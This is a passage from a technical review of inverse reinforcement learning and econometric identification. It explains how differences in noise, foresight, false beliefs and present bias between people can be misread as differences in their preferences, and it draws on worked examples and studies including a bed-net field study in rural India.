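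Suppose a careless person has A's tastes and patience but a noise level of 2 instead of 0.5. This person takes the far reward 68% of the time, compared with 95% for A. An analyst who assumes a noise level of 0.5 for both can explain the difference by dividing the careless person's rewards by four, to 0.25 for the near reward and 0.75 for the far one. With ten careful and ten careless people and a concentration parameter of 1, a Dirichlet process mixture would separate the two groups after about a dozen choices per person.

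A difference in scale alone is fairly easy to recognise, because the far reward is still worth three times the near one. But analysts often fix one reward to estimate the rest. If the near reward is fixed at 1, the careless person's far reward is estimated at 1.62, and the two groups seem to value the far reward differently. The rewards 1 and 1.62 are equivalent to 0.25 and 0.75 by potential shaping, but an analyst who looked only at the fitted numbers would not notice.

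Giving each person their own noise level is an obvious remedy. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, fit one shared reward function, plus a noise level and a personal deviation from the shared reward for each demonstrator. They prove that the true shared reward is one of the best-fitting answers, but not the only one. They also warn that the basic fit allows a shared reward of zero and a separate deviation for each demonstrator, which would in effect give everyone their own reward type. Their practical version penalises large deviations to discourage this.

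Their grid experiment does use several demonstrators with one true reward. They simulated five demonstrators at a time, with 40 trajectories each, and tried 121 combinations of noise and bias. The behaviour their method recovered performed 30% better on average than the behaviour maximum entropy IRL recovered. But the simulated demonstrators misjudged the reward itself, and all planned with the same foresight.

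Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the ambiguity of scale by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. They also study many imperfect demonstrators who share a true reward, and prove that maximum entropy IRL can keep making an error of fixed size even when each demonstrator has a separate noise level, on datasets from which their own method would recover the true reward almost exactly. One reason is that fitting by likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. The proof uses specially constructed datasets, so it shows that separate noise levels can fail to fix the error, but not how often they fail.

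### Assuming the wrong limitation

*Human irrationality* compares the damage from different wrong assumptions. It simulates eight departures from perfect planning, including softmax noise, a fixed horizon, a low discount factor and excessive optimism. The main test used 20 random environments with ten states each and 64 possible reward functions. The score was the probability the analyst assigned to the true reward function after watching the simulated person.

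When the analyst assumed softmax noise but the person had some other bias, the analyst could become so confident in wrong answers that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior would have been better. In one example, which resembles D's situation, a person on a small grid who plans at most four steps ahead goes for a nearby reward because a larger one is out of range. The softmax analyst infers that the larger reward can't be much better than the nearby one.

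Assuming a low discount factor when the person really had a fixed horizon, or the reverse, still gave the analyst much better inferences than assuming noise alone. Fitting a discount factor to a person like D is therefore wrong but may be a useful approximation, at least when some rewards are within range.

With the correct model, a short horizon can even make a person's wants easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward settings, an analyst needs 1.39 nats of information to identify the right one. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 nats, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed only 0.004. The far-sighted drivers merged into traffic similarly under all four settings, but the short-sighted ones sometimes left the road to overtake, and only when they cared a lot about speed. A short horizon can make near rewards easier to infer, but it also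 hides distant ones, which is why an analyst can't learn anything about the far reward from D's choices.

All of these tests involve one simulated person at a time, so none compares people with equal rewards and different biases.

### Estimating how much people plan

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) warn in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that a careless treatment of planning limits may attribute behaviour to "differing intentions rather than different inference procedures". In their opening example, someone in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the orange star is harder to find, they go to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star hasn't lengthened. No reward function explains both choices if the person plans perfectly. Adding softmax noise doesn't help, because the noise depends on how good each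 route is, not on how hard the route is to find.

In the model, each person has a computation budget, such as the number of steps they search before acting. The method works with any planning procedure that improves its answer gradually and can stop at any time. One long run also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets, so the analyst can test every budget with little more computation than the largest one requires. The analyst then estimates one shared reward function, along with a distribution of budgets for each person or group.

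They tested this in three settings:

- **Mazes.** They fixed the values of five exits and simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, against 20% for a softmax model. The softmax model found no significant differences between the agents.
- **Descriptions of colours.** In 46,994 rounds of a game, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. The weakest pairs appeared to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes allowed for how the listener would interpret them. But the model identified the target colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the noise-based version.
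- **Chess.** Using about 75,000 moves by people of known strength, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for an existing model that also adjusts to the player's strength. The estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

The maze result is the clearest, but Jacob and colleagues generated the data from the same planning model they fitted. Even then, some prediction errors remained, which they attribute entirely to errors in the estimated rewards. With human players, accuracy improved very little, though the budgets changed in sensible ways.

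All three tests involve several demonstrators and assume that they share a reward. The chess model assumes that everyone wants to win, so it can't misclassify a weak player as someone who wants to lose pieces. Jacob and colleagues did not run the opposite test, in which the analyst assumes equal planning and lets the rewards differ.

More recent work models foresight as changing from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a motorway-overtaking game. For each person, they trained several policies that shared one reward function but added up rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing game. A separate program then estimated which policy best described the person in each situation.

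On rounds kept out of the training data, this method predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing game, compared with 54.9% for an IRL method that assumes unlimited foresight. In the overtaking game, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Imitating the players without inferring any reward did better than both methods, predicting 68.9% of actions in the crossing game and 79.4% in the overtaking game.

The estimated planning depth needs some caution because each policy also learns an estimate of what lies beyond its horizon. If that estimate were perfect, the number of steps planned would not affect the average result. In the overtaking game, a measure of how people's depth changed near other cars also reproduced poorly between training runs.

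Allowing for limited foresight did not change the inferred rewards much. The rewards inferred this way correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game, close to the agreement between repeated runs of a single method. This could mean that unequal foresight distorts rewards only slightly in these games. But the comparison covers only situations that the players reached, and the two methods differ in other ways.

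All players in each game had the same scoring rule, which makes these data unusually good for testing whether differences in planning create false differences in reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues fitted a separate reward function to each player but did not report whether the players' rewards became more alike once their foresight could vary.

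## False beliefs about the world

Someone who is patient and plans far ahead can still make choices that don't get them what they want, because they are wrong about the facts. An analyst who assumes that everyone knows the facts will interpret the mistake as a preference.

### Two kinds of mistake

People can be wrong about the current state of the world or about what their actions do. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone travels to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes they knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. A commuter might instead be wrong about what an action does, and avoid a back road because they think it is slow. An analyst who knows that the road is fast may infer that the commuter dislikes narrow lanes.

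The first kind of mistake usually ends when the person sees the truth, as the walker does at the café door. The second can last for years, because a commuter who never takes the back road won't find out how fast it is.

The analyst can also be mistaken. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a sensible plan can look irrational if the person knows something the analyst doesn't. If the analyst wrongly thinks a person is able to do something, the person will seem to value not doing it.

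### How the error enters the reward

As before, the apparent reward is the demonstrator's Q value minus the discounted future as the analyst calculates it. The Q value contains the future that the demonstrator expects, with probabilities q(s′ | s, a), but the analyst subtracts the future under the true probabilities p(s′ | s, a). This leaves

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [q(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

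A false belief does no harm if it only confuses outcomes that are equally good.

Suppose arriving at work is worth 10 to the commuter, γ is 0.95, and the back road takes two steps. After one step on it, the commuter would be one step from work, which is worth 9.5. But they expect to be four steps away, which is worth 8.15. The apparent reward for turning onto the back road is therefore 0.95 × (9.5 − 8.15) = 1.3 lower than the true one. For a destination worth 20, it would be 2.6 lower. No fixed dislike of the road fits both, so one commuter's trips to different places could end up in different reward types.

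A person who believes an action can lead to an impossible outcome can appear to enjoy the action itself. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. Suppose swallowing it has a reward of −1, recovery is worth 10, staying ill is worth 0, and the person thinks the drug works 30% of the time. The apparent reward for taking it is −1 + 0.95 × (3 − 0) = 1.85, so the person seems to like taking the drug. The analyst can't explain the behaviour by a stronger wish to recover, because in the analyst's model the drug never leads to recovery.

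### A reward of 3 that looks like 0.6

In the two-goal example, A values the near reward at 1 and the far reward at 3. Suppose another person, E, has the same tastes, patience and noise level as A, but thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that the far reward is there, when in fact it always is. E can't check without making the trip.

E values the far option at 0.2 × 3 × 0.95⁴ = 0.49 and the near one at 0.95, so E takes the far reward 28% of the time. An analyst who assumes that E knows the reward is there must solve 0.95⁴x = 0.49, and so infers a reward of x = 0.6.

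The choices in this task determine only the product of the probability and the value. Someone who values the far reward at 0.6 and is certain of getting it would behave exactly like E, and so would someone who values it at 1.2 and gives it an even chance. Increasing the reward doesn't distinguish between these people. If its true value doubled to 6, the analyst would infer 1.2, the same value they would infer for someone who cares a fifth as much about all rewards of that kind.

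Moving the reward doesn't distinguish this sort of false belief from a stable lack of interest either, since the inferred value is 0.6 at every distance. It does let an analyst rule out impatience as the explanation for E's choices, because the inferred value for B, the impatient person, changes with distance.

With ten people like A, ten like E and a concentration parameter of 1, a Dirichlet process mixture would separate the two groups after about four choices each. It would infer one type that wants the far reward and another that hardly does, even though the groups differ only in what they have heard. An assistant that accepted this result would leave E alone, although telling E that the reward is there would raise their rate of taking it from 28% to 95%.

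### When people learn during the study

E's belief changes with experience. Suppose E starts out as if they had found the reward on one of five trips, and from then on finds it every time. After k successful trips, E's estimate of the chance of finding the reward is (1 + k)/(5 + k). The table ignores trips E might make just to find out more.

| Successful trips so far | E's estimate of the chance | Takes far reward | Far reward inferred |
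|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 28% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 63% | 1.50 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 88% | 2.40 |

E values the far reward at 3 throughout. If the analyst enters each month of choices as a separate record, the analysis may place E's early records in a type that puts no value on the far reward and the later ones in A's type. The analyst could easily report that E's tastes had changed.

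Luck can also leave people who started out identical with different beliefs. E learns only by making the trip, and about one in five people like E will not have made it after five choices. Pessimistic mistakes tend to outlast optimistic ones because people who expect to find nothing rarely go and look.

Rawat and Rust note that a model of gradual learning has to include the person's current beliefs in the state. The analyst doesn't observe these beliefs and has to reconstruct them from the person's experiences, using assumptions about what the person believed at first and how they update.

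At each stage of E's learning, some reward function matches E's choices exactly. Banerjee and colleagues constructed a case in which a limited reward function could not match the choices of a simulated driver who often overlooks ice. They generated 100 trajectories and fitted an IRL model to them. The model included the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones, as well as adjust the noise and the discount factor. The best fit was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided the second of two icy patches that the driver had used about equally.

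This driver decides what to notice once per trip, so they may behave differently at the same spot on different trips. A more flexible reward would probably have fitted better, but a single reward function can match only the average of these trips, not the pattern within each one. A clustering method might therefore add types.

### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

One remedy is to estimate what each person believes as well as what they want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) try to infer a demonstrator's reward function, what the demonstrator believes actions do, and what actions really do. Their method looks for the combination that makes both the observed actions and the observed outcomes most likely. The actions depend on the reward and the beliefs, while the outcomes depend only on what actions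 really do.

The experiment used a map made from a satellite image. A move succeeds 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so the demonstrator has to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, safer routes. The method recovered the dynamics more accurately than counting outcomes did, and it needed fewer demonstrations than two older IRL methods to predict behaviour well. It could do this because someone who walks around a forest reveals that it is hard to cross, even if nobody in the data tries to cross it. But the experiment assumed that the demonstrator's beliefs were correct, so it doesn't show that the method can detect false ones.

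Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study false beliefs in two stages. The analyst first watches a person do tasks with known rewards and looks for the beliefs that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. The analyst then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the rewards in new tasks. The first stage needs several tasks, because with only one, the analyst could explain any action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight to the goal.

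In one simulation on a 7 by 7 grid, the user had mixed up the four direction buttons, for instance pressing "left" when that button moves them down. Standard IRL failed to learn useful rewards from this user, while the two-stage method learned accurate ones. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues report that their own method could in principle learn beliefs without known rewards, but that this was usually too difficult in practice.

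They also tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, treating each of nine landing sites as a separate task. The players' actions made the most sense in a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one, as if the players underestimated gravity. A program then worked out where each player seemed to think an action would take them, and chose the action that would really take them there. Players landed successfully much more often with this help, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

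The help worked, which suggests that the estimated beliefs were useful, but this doesn't prove that the players held them. A slower game would also help players who understood the physics but reacted too slowly. The study also did not infer the players' rewards.

Reddy and colleagues fitted each player's beliefs about the game's physics separately and got the same answer as from the pooled data of earlier players. If everyone shares a misconception, ignoring it leads to the same wrong reward for everyone, so it doesn't create spurious reward types. However, their method chose from only 100 candidate versions of the physics, so it could have missed smaller differences between players.

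Another approach is to estimate beliefs and rewards together, starting from the expectation that people's beliefs are mostly right. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) add a term to the fit, weighted by λ, that favours beliefs under which the observed outcomes are likely. They warn that without some such restriction, an analyst can't tell whether a person finds an outcome highly rewarding or is falsely optimistic about reaching it. They say their own restriction only partly solves this problem.

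Wei and colleagues tested the effect of λ on a 5 by 5 grid with a single rewarding corner, using 100 trajectories from a simulated expert. At λ = 0.001, the method inferred that the expert believed it could move diagonally towards the goal, which the grid doesn't allow, and gave high rewards to squares far from the corner. At 0.5 and 10, it made fewer of these errors and placed the reward in or near the corner. The experiment shows that when λ restricts beliefs too weakly, the method can attribute false beliefs to an expert who doesn't hold them. Wei and colleagues leave to future work whether the method can find false beliefs that people really have.

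For someone like E, the choice of λ could determine the analyst's conclusion. A high λ would lead the analyst to conclude that E knows the reward is there but doesn't much want it, while a low λ would allow the conclusion that E wants it but doubts that it is there. Both explanations fit E's choices equally well, so observing more choices of the same kind would not help the analyst decide between them.

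### Assuming that people are right, or asking them

Economists have long accepted that a person's choices alone do not reveal their rewards, discounting and beliefs separately. In a problem with ten states and three actions, the choices provide only 20 independent numbers, but there are 30 unknown rewards, and the person's beliefs about what each action does add another 270 unknowns.

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, which removes all 270. The economist John Muth proposed this idea in 1961. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Moll, 2024) explains that under this assumption, the probabilities in people's heads match the ones the model generates. The analyst can then estimate the true probabilities from observed outcomes and treat them as everybody's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption.

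Assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate can produce the error derived above, and the analyst may not notice because a flexible reward function fits the choices whether or not the assumption holds. Some IRL methods learn directly from recorded outcomes without specifying transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume accurate beliefs.

Rational expectations is a more plausible assumption in some settings than in others. Moll considers a person deciding whether to take out a mortgage. In many modern economic models, rational expectations would require this person to forecast interest rates by forecasting how wealth will be distributed across the whole economy. Economists struggle to do that calculation even with the best available methods, so it is hard to believe that households do it. The assumption is more plausible for a driver who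 uses the same road every day and sees how long the trip takes.

Dropping the assumption also creates a problem, because some set of beliefs can explain almost any behaviour. Moll therefore wants any replacement to be practical to compute, to agree with evidence about what people expect, and to let beliefs respond when the world changes.

An analyst who already knows the reward can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the analyst can then infer from the serves how players think each serve direction affects their chances of winning. This works well for tennis, but it can't show whether people want different things, because it assumes the reward from the start.

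The remaining option is to ask people what they believe, as economists did in the bed-net study described in the next section. If E reports a probability of 0.2, the analyst can divide the inferred 0.6 by 0.2 to recover the true value of 3, which puts E in the same type as A.

The inferred value depends heavily on the accuracy of the probability E reports, especially when that probability is small. If E says 0.1, the analyst infers a value of 6, and if E says 0.3, the analyst infers 2. People may also act on a different belief from the one they report. No survey could ask about all 270 probabilities in the small problem above, so the analyst has to pick the few that seem to matter and assume that people are right about the rest.

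Answers also go out of date. If the analyst asks E at the start and applies the answer to choices made after 15 successful trips, they will divide 2.4 by 0.2 and conclude that E values the far reward at 12. They would then find a type that seems obsessed with the far reward instead of one that seems not to care about it. Asking again later would fix this for the period the study covers. To predict what E would do under a new policy, the analyst would also need to know how the policy would change E's beliefs, which the answers alone don't reveal.

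## What econometrics says about separating time preference from utility

Even an analyst who knows exactly what people believe can't tell from their choices alone whether they want a future reward only a little or want it a lot but discount it heavily. Rust proved a version of this in 1994, and in 2002 Magnac and Thesmar worked out how far the ambiguity extends. Economists have since studied what extra information would resolve it, both for a single kind of person and for populations that mix several kinds.

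### Why any discount factor fits

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set out the argument. The analyst picks one action as a reference, such as buying nothing, and sets its reward to zero in every state. Call this action 0. The analyst can then choose any discount factor γ̂ and work out the rewards in three steps:

1. Solve V(s) = −σ log P(0 | s) + γ̂ Σ p(s′ | s, 0) V(s′) for the value of every state. These are ordinary linear equations with one solution.
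2. Add σ log P(a | s) to V(s) to get the Q value of each other action.
3. Subtract γ̂ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) from each Q value to get the reward.

The resulting rewards reproduce the choices exactly, and no others do so at that discount factor. This is Cao and colleagues' result, except that fixing the reference action's reward also removes the freedom that potential shaping allows. The choices provide just enough information to determine the remaining rewards, so they cannot also identify the discount factor.

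Abbring and Daljord report that empirical researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, or assume a particular formula for utility that happens to determine it. In the second case, the estimate depends on both the formula and the assumed distribution of the hidden shocks. An analyst who assumes a formula for utility but almost nothing about that distribution can't rule out any discount factor between 0 and 1.

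Setting the reference reward to zero also has a drawback, because it can change the model's predictions about what people would do under a new policy, even though no choice data can show that the assumption is wrong.

### Changing the future without changing the present

Econometricians usually separate time preference from utility with an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some observed variable changes a person's expected future payoffs but not the current payoff. If people respond to such a variable, they must care about the future, and the strength of their response shows how much.

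Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then all of the costs up to $5,726. Within the 25% range, a prescription has the same price and medical benefit however close the patient is to the $2,510 threshold. But a patient close to the threshold late in the year has a reason to hold back, because spending now makes later prescriptions more expensive. A patient who ignored the future would hold back only after crossing it.

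To turn this into an equation, let G(s) be the additional future value that action a brings in state s, compared with the reference action:

G(s) = Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, 0)] V(s′)

The softmax formula then gives σ log [P(a | s)/P(0 | s)] = r(s, a) + γG(s). If the action has the same immediate reward in states s₁ and s₂, subtracting one equation from the other removes that reward:

σ log [P(a | s₁)/P(0 | s₁)] − σ log [P(a | s₂)/P(0 | s₂)] = γ [G(s₁) − G(s₂)]

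The analyst observes everything on the left side of the equation. Step 1 gives V, and therefore G, on the right for any trial value of γ. The discount factor γ is the only unknown in this equation, which is Abbring and Daljord's moment condition.

Distance can play the same role in the two-goal example. B takes the far reward 72%, 40% and 28% of the time when it is two, four and six steps away. Suppose the analyst assumes that the near reward n and the far reward f keep their values at every distance, and that travelling has no reward of its own. B's choices then give three equations:

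fγ² − nγ = 0.480

fγ⁴ − nγ = −0.211

fγ⁶ − nγ = −0.460

Subtracting the second from the first gives fγ²(1 − γ²) = 0.691, and subtracting the third from the second gives fγ⁴(1 − γ²) = 0.249. Dividing the second result by the first gives γ² = 0.36. So γ is 0.6, f is 3 and n is 1, which are the correct values. The same calculation for A gives 0.95, 3 and 1, so A and B have the same reward type but different discount factors.

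This result depends mainly on the assumption about travelling. An analyst who allowed each step its own penalty could still fit B perfectly with a discount factor of 0.95, using penalties like those calculated earlier. The assumption also corrects only for time preference. For E, who doubts that the far reward exists, the calculation gives the right discount factor of 0.95 but a far reward of 0.6, so E stays in a separate type.

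### When several discount factors solve the equation

Abbring and Daljord showed that an exclusion restriction isn't enough to determine the discount factor γ, although many applied papers treat it as enough. The value function V also depends on γ, so a larger difference in future value can offset a smaller γ and leave their product unchanged.

Suppose the analyst knows that the near reward is worth 1 but sees B's choices only at two and four steps. Two pairs of values fit those choices exactly. The true pair is a discount factor of 0.6 and a far reward of 3. The other is a discount factor of 0.26 and a far reward of 10.8, which describes someone far more impatient with a much stronger desire for the far reward. Only the choices at six steps distinguish the two, since B takes the far reward 28% of the time there and the wrong pair predicts 37%.

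Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation. With their numbers, the three steps above give the action an immediate reward in the two matched states of about 0.08 with the first discount factor and 0.28 with the second.

The number of solutions is nevertheless limited. The right-hand side of the moment condition is a sum of powers of γ. Unless such a function is constant, it takes any given value at only finitely many points in a range of γ that stops short of 1. It isn't constant if the person's choices differ between the two states, or if the states differ in a way that would matter to someone who cared very slightly about the future. Abbring and Daljord could not rule out infinitely many solutions approaching 1. Their later work with Iskhakov, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in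 Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, ruled this out by showing that there are never more solutions than states.

In some problems, at most one value of γ satisfies the moment condition. Rust's best-known study concerned a manager deciding when to replace bus engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so what happens after a replacement doesn't depend on the old mileage, and the moment condition is linear in γ. To use it, the analyst has to assume that running the bus costs the same at two particular mileages, which Abbring and Daljord call questionable in this case.

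More than one exclusion restriction usually helps, because the true discount factor must solve every restriction's equation, while the false solutions generally differ from one equation to the next. But sampling error can obscure which solution the equations share. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, two restrictions together identify a true value of 0.90. They then altered the choice probabilities so slightly that they were unchanged to two decimal places. The altered data were compatible with any discount factor from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91.

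Data can sometimes contradict a model with an exclusion restriction, but never an unrestricted model. D, who looks only three steps ahead, takes the far reward 98% of the time at two steps and 12% of the time at both four and six. No discount factor and pair of rewards satisfy the three equations for D, so the analyst learns that something in the model is wrong. In other cases, a false restriction may produce an ordinary-looking but wrong solution, and the analyst can then detect the error only from outside knowledge.

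### Adding present bias

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* proves that for any assumed β and γ, some set of rewards fits a sophisticated person's choices exactly. Because present bias adds an unknown, the analyst now needs at least two exclusion restrictions. Each gives a polynomial equation in β and γ, and the two equations have a limited number of joint solutions, except in special cases where they overlap.

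A three-period problem shows where the information to separate β from γ comes from. In the second period, the person weighs the present against one later period, which has weight βγ. Second-period choices alone cannot separate β from γ, because they depend only on the product. In the first period, the person must also consider how their second-period self will trade off periods two and three. The first-period self wants that trade-off to use γ, but the second-period self will use βγ. First-period choices therefore depend on β and γ separately.

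However, the dependence is weak. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated 100 datasets of a million people each, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The estimates of β and γ spread out along the curve βγ = 0.4. The estimates of the product were fairly precise, but those of the separate values were not, even with far more people than most studies could recruit. When the researchers fitted an exponential model to such data, they estimated a discount factor of 0.40, which equals βγ.

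An exponential estimate from real data may therefore contain some present bias. The same paper cites a study of American households' margarine purchases that used the prices of rival brands as the excluded variable. A rival's price today helps to predict its price next week, but does not change how much a household enjoys the brand it is buying. The estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week. Taken literally, this means that households value a benefit four weeks away at less than 3% of what it would be worth to them now, which is hard to believe as a description of ordinary patience.

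Fang and Wang made the best-known earlier attempt at this problem in a 2015 study of women's decisions about mammograms. Their model allowed people to be partly naive about their own bias, and they claimed that exclusion restrictions would almost always identify it. Abbring and Daljord argued in a published comment that this claim has no implications for whether the model is identified, and that the main proof is incorrect and incomplete. They still think the model may well be identified.

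Tsubota's result for problems with a fixed end date gives a single answer instead of a short list, because it assumes more. Besides being sophisticated and having the same utility function in every period, the person must know the true transition probabilities, and the analyst needs pairs of actions that give the same immediate utility. The time remaining then acts as an excluded variable, because it affects expected future utility but not the immediate utility of an action. The method does not extend to partly naive people, because their behaviour depends on what they expect to choose later, and choice data show only what they actually choose.

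### Counting kinds of behaviour

All these results assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities of each type of person. In a mixed population, the analyst observes only averages over the types and has to separate the types first.

As with A and B in the two-goal example, this requires observing repeated choices by the same people. In a mixed population, people repeat their earlier choices more often than they would if everyone were alike. With several situations and periods, the analyst can arrange the frequencies of pairs of choices in a matrix, and the rank of that matrix is a lower bound on the number of types.

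In 2009, Kasahara and Shimotsu showed under what conditions this kind of reasoning recovers the types completely. In a simple case, three periods of data per person are enough if people face at least as many different situations as there are types and the types respond to them differently. If past choices affect present ones, as with habits, six periods are enough.

These conditions concern only behaviour. The matrix for A and B has rank two because they choose differently, and it would also have rank two if B were as patient as A but cared less about the far reward. Once the analyst has each type's choice probabilities, the non-identification result applies to each type separately. So even a perfect count of behavioural types does not determine the number of reward types.

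### Bed nets in Odisha

In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020, revised December 2025) tried to do both at once with field data. They studied why poor households in a malarial part of rural India so often went without insecticide-treated bed nets. Respondents estimated that a working man's malaria episode cost about 2,900 rupees on average. A single net cost 173 rupees on credit, or three to four days' farm wages.

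The data cover 566 households that were clients of a local micro-lender in 2007 and 2008. The nets need fresh insecticide every six months, so each household faced up to three decisions: whether to buy, and whether to re-treat the net after six and twelve months. Buyers could choose between two contracts. The standard contract let them decide at each re-treatment whether to pay 15 rupees for it. The commitment contract cost 203 rupees and included both re-treatments. About half the households bought nets, and they split almost evenly between the contracts. After six months, households re-treated 92% of the nets under the commitment contract but only 36% of those under the standard contract.

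The excluded variable is what each household believed about malaria. Interviewers asked people to hold up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch malaria within a year with no net, an untreated net and a treated net. Mahajan and colleagues assume that these beliefs affect the decision to buy only through the expected future. If two households differ only in how well they think treated nets work, the difference in their purchases shows how much weight they give to the months ahead. The assumption would fail if owning a trusted net brought immediate peace of mind.

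The study also required a signal of each household's type. Respondents chose between 10 rupees in one month and a larger sum in four months, and then between the same amounts in four and seven months. About a quarter, at least once, took the earlier payment in the first case but waited in the second, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. The signal can be unreliable, but it must be related to type, and it must not help predict a household's choices once its type is known.

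### From choices to types and preferences

The general method has four steps:

1. Find the number of types from the rank of a matrix of joint choice frequencies.
2. Recover each type's choice probabilities. The signal changes the mix of types but not how each type behaves, so comparing households with different signals separates the mixture. This replaces the long records that Kasahara and Shimotsu's approach needs.
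3. Label each type as time-consistent, naive or sophisticated.
4. Infer each type's utility and time preferences.

The third step relies on naive people mispredicting their own later choices. For each type, the analyst calculates the γ that would explain its first-period choices if its members correctly foresaw their later ones. This γ is the same in every state for time-consistent and sophisticated people, but it varies for naive people because their forecasts are wrong by different amounts in different states. The analyst then compares γ with the product βγ to distinguish time-consistent people from sophisticated ones.

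For naive people, the general method gives only a range for β and γ. For partly naive people, who are aware of some of their bias, it identifies none of the time preferences. In their application, Mahajan and colleagues therefore assumed that exactly three types exist, that nobody is partly naive, and that everyone has the same γ. They also assumed a fixed formula for utility, in which the benefit of a net depends on the household's size, assets, attitude to risk and whether it owns an old net, with a separate constant for each type.

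### Present bias and tastes together

Mahajan and colleagues estimate that 36% of people are time-consistent, 48% are naive and 16% are sophisticated. They estimate a six-month discount factor of almost exactly 1. Present bias is extreme, with β at 0.06 for naive people and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, so a benefit worth 100 rupees in six months counts for 6 or 16 rupees now. Most of the earlier estimates of β they cite lie between 0.4 and 0.9.

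The types also differ in their preferences. Time-consistent people get a baseline utility of 1.11 from buying or re-treating a net, before the adjustments for household characteristics. That baseline is 1.08 lower for naive people and 1.12 lower for sophisticated ones, which puts both close to zero. In this model, then, present bias explains only part of why so many households went without.

When the researchers removed the differences in utility between types and households, both values of β fell to 0.01 and the shared discount factor fell to 0.03. The model then had to attribute every household's reluctance to its attitude to time, even if the household simply had less use for a net. This is the reverse of the error that creates spurious reward types. The standard errors in the restricted version run from 0.13 to 0.25, so only the direction of the change is informative.

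Treating everyone as a single time-consistent type had a similar effect, giving a discount factor of 0.01. Mahajan and colleagues did not fit the model closest to ordinary reward clustering, which would fix one conventional discount factor for everyone, rule out present bias and let only tastes vary between types.

They also estimate what present bias cost these households in extra malaria. The median is 812 rupees using the households' own beliefs about nets and 488 rupees using medical evidence. Their comparison seems to remove taste differences between types along with present bias. If so, the figures include the cost of wanting nets less, and an assistant that used them to decide how strongly to recommend nets would override some tastes as well as correct some mistakes.

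### Who bought the commitment contract

In these estimates, buying the commitment contract is almost no evidence of sophistication, although researchers often treat demand for commitment as a sign of it. About 9% of people who bought the commitment contract are sophisticated, compared with about 8% of those who bought the standard contract. About two-thirds of both groups are time-consistent.

Mahajan and colleagues report that naive people were, if anything, more interested in the commitment contract than sophisticated people, although their published type shares imply that interest was nearly equal. They attribute the difference to sophisticated people discounting the future so heavily that any bed net has little appeal.

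They also tried reading each household's type directly from its survey answers and its choice of contract. Both values of β were then very close to 1, which means almost no present bias, and the discount factor fell to 0.08. Sorting households by a plausible but unreliable sign of their type thus completely changed the account of how they plan.

### How firm the estimates are

To reduce the number of parameters, Mahajan and colleagues used a formula from genetics that derives the shares of all three types from a single number ψ. The time-consistent share is ψ², the naive share is 2ψ(1 − ψ) and the sophisticated share is (1 − ψ)². Under this formula, an estimated time-consistent share of 36% implies that the other two are 48% and 16%. The study therefore gives no independent evidence that naive people outnumber sophisticated ones by three to one.

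The shares of each type also barely vary with the survey signal. Among people with no preference reversals, 36.0% are time-consistent, compared with 35.0% of those with at least one. The method relies on the signal to separate the types, so with such a small difference, much of the separation probably comes from the assumed formulas. A weak signal is unsurprising because all the payments in the survey were at least a month away, and in the model with β and γ, present bias shrinks every future payment equally and gives no reason for a reversal. Reversals might also reflect difficulty with arithmetic, as Enke and colleagues' experiments suggest. If people who have that difficulty also buy nets differently, this would violate the assumption that the signal gives no further information about choices once type is known.

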